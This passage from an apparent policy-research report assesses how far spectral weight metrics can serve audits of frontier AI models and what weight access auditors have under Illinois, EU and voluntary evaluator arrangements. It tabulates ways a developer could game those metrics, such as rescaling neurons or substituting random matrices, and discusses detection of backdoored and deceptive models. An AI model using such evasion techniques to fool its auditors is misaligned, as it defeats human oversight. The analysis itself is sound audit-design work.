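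All these corrections protect against mistaking noise for structure, but healthy trained layers are not noise. In *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, the internal matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B had heavier tails than matched Gaussian matrices, as expected of any competently trained model. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) rejects the Marchenko–Pastur law as a test for planted changes for this reason. The random baseline can identify layers that look untrained, but deciding whether a trained layer is abnormal requires comparing it with a collection of healthy trained models.

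### Too few reference models

If the audited model is as healthy as n reference models and its developer trained it in the same way, its chance of looking more extreme than all of them is 1/(n + 1). With four reference models, that chance is 20%. Lowering it to 1% takes 99 reference models if each model gets a single score, such as the departure of its most unusual matrix. Testing 300 matrices separately, with the 1% threshold corrected for multiple tests, would take about 30,000 reference models.

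Frontier models are much scarcer than that. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful exceed 10²⁶ operations in training, and analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Even if competing developers shared the weights of all 30, a healthy model would still rank as the most extreme about 3% of the time. The 30 would also differ in architecture, optimiser and initialisation, all of which can change α, and nobody would have verified that they were healthy.

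Smaller open-weight models are plentiful, but many are fine-tuned versions of a few base models. A hundred descendants of Llama, or a hundred checkpoints from one training run, have nearly the same spectra and provide little more information than one model. Comparing each matrix with matrices of the same type in neighbouring blocks needs no other model, though α changes with depth even in healthy models. These comparisons are good enough for choosing which layers to test first, but they can't support a stated error rate.

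### What a developer could change

A developer who knows which metrics an examiner will use can change many of them without improving the model.

| Change | Metrics it moves | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply one ReLU layer by b and divide the next by b | Each layer's norms, weighted alpha, log α-norm, sharpness | α, stable rank, outlier counts, the average log norm |
| Rescale single neurons | α, stable rank, traps, norms, free energy | The same metrics after balancing the neurons |
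| Mix the coordinates of a query and key matrix | The spectrum of each matrix | The spectrum of their product |
| Reorder neurons | Entry-by-entry comparison with another model | All spectra |
| Replace a robust layer with a random matrix | Every metric of that layer | Comparison with shuffled copies |
| Train with a chosen set of singular values | Every metric computed from singular values | Tests on data |

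Preen and Smith describe the log α-norm and the log spectral norm as easier to compare between architectures because they include the scale of the weights. Including the scale also makes them easy to manipulate.

An examiner can undo the rescaling of neurons by balancing them. For each neuron, the examiner multiplies the incoming weights and divides the outgoing weights by the factor that makes their lengths equal. In the two-weight network, this turns (10, 0.1) back into (1, 1). In a deep network, balancing one neuron unbalances its neighbours, so the examiner repeats the process until the weights stop changing. All rescaled versions of the network end at the same weights. The reference models need balancing too, because it changes their spectra.

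The product of the query and key matrices needs more care in the many current models that use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the word's position in the text. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the product as position-dependent, so the examiner has one product for each distance between words. The rotations also limit manipulation, because a developer can only rescale and rotate the coordinates in pairs and can no longer make all the singular values of the query matrix equal.

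A developer could improve a bad α with little effort by replacing robust layers with random matrices. Among random 512 by 512 matrices, 17% had an α in the supposedly healthy range, so finding one would take about six draws. For a matrix in GPT-2 Large, it would take about 180 draws. The replacement would pass a check on α but fail a comparison with its shuffled copies, because a random matrix looks the same after shuffling.

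Training with a chosen spectrum is harder to detect. Mason-Williams and colleagues did it only with small networks, which lost some accuracy, and nobody appears to have tried it on a large language model. Developers can also lower α by adjusting each layer's learning rate, as He, Tu and colleagues did in *One LR Doesn't Fit All* to train better language models. If a regulator published a pass mark for α, developers could meet it in ways unrelated to quality.

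### Which audit questions the spectra can answer

| Question | Strength of the spectral evidence | What else the examiner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which model does this one come from? | Strong for ordinary fine-tuning, weaker for merged or disguised models | The weights of candidate ancestors |
| Has someone tampered with the weights? | Good with a trusted earlier copy, weak without one | The earlier copy, or many clean and altered models |
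| Are some layers under-trained? | Fair | Shuffled copies and ordinary text |
| Has the model memorised or overfitted? | Weak outside controlled experiments | New examples, and ideally the training data |
| Is it deceptive, does it have hidden objectives, or is it dangerously capable? | None | Tests of behaviour and study of its internal activity |

If the examiner has a trusted earlier copy of the weights, a hash shows whether they have changed, and the spectrum of the difference shows what kind of change it was. Otherwise, the examiner has to recognise tampering from a single set of weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden triggers, lists the largest singular values among the features a detector can use, along with simple statistics such as the mean and standard deviation of the weights, but claims only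 that backdoored models may show unusual patterns in these features. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) compares the weights that lead to each class in a classifier's last layer, and warns that the signs of a backdoor vary with the architecture, the data and the attack. A detector for one kind of model therefore has to be recalibrated for another.

None of the spectral studies described above tests for deception, hidden objectives or dangerous capabilities. Such a study may exist, but the spectrum of a finished model would probably not help much. A spectrum shows how strongly a layer responds along its main directions, but not what those directions mean. Many of the behaviours that worry auditors could also arise in fine-tuning, which barely changes α. Zhang and colleagues' lineage signature relies on this, so a model that learned to deceive during fine-tuning would probably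 have almost the same signature as the honest model it started from.

The closest evidence is about narrower behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan detected backdoors from changes in the weights, but they needed the base model and text that triggered the backdoors. *Spectral Tail Interventions* makes small edits to the spectrum to look for weight structure that reasoning depends on, and argues for examining individual layers and attention heads rather than one spectrum for the whole model. But reasoning is a general ability, and a model that reasons well is not necessarily dangerous.

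### Do auditors get the weights?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that access to weights, activations and gradients lets auditors mount stronger attacks, interpret the model and fine-tune it. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, adds that without deeper access governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Neither argument depends on spectral metrics. If auditors obtain weights for these reasons, a spectral check takes little extra work, but the metrics are too weak to justify that access on their own.

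| Arrangement | Start | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Not named in the summary of the access rule |
| EU Commission evaluations | 2 August 2026 | The Commission may request it |
| METR at Anthropic | October 2026 | Not named, and architecture is off limits |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | November 2026 | Some access to checkpoints and model internals, with no stated right to copy weights |

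Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Under SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", according to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The audit covers whether the developer followed its own published safety framework. An auditor could probably demand weights only if they were needed to determine this, and a spectral check would rarely justify the demand. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. Hashes recorded at each stage would be better evidence of this protection than any spectrum. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor must also follow the developer's security rules, and no state body has an explicit right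 to see the unredacted report.

The European Commission has much broader powers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, the Commission may evaluate general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it may request access to model weights, source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to and beyond what the provider's own employees have. With access to the weights and the hosting infrastructure, an examiner could compute the spectra and confirm that the servers run the same weights. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging, so that the provider can't see which layers the examiner inspects. The Commission has to decide in each case what access the evaluation needs.

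In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive it. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six METR employees can use internal systems roughly as Anthropic's risk assessment teams do, but cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The exclusion of model architecture probably rules out an ordinary spectral check, because a list of singular values reveals the number of matrices and the smaller dimension of each.

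Auditors may also be unable to publish the evidence behind their conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions removed information that could help other developers. Layer-by-layer spectral results could well be redacted for the same reason.

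OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements, signed in November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI offers resources including model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the assessment. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes terms that let METR collect outputs from checkpoints of one large training run. Goodfire comes closest to the access a spectral check needs, since it will analyse model internals, though mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Both thezvi and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) conclude that the access falls short of what OpenAI promised in September.

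A developer that will not reveal its architecture could run an agreed program and return only how much each weight matrix's spectrum differs from the spectra of its shuffled copies, with the results in random order. An evaluator could then count the layers that look untrained without learning their shapes. The evaluator would still need a way to check that the developer ran the program on the deployed weights.
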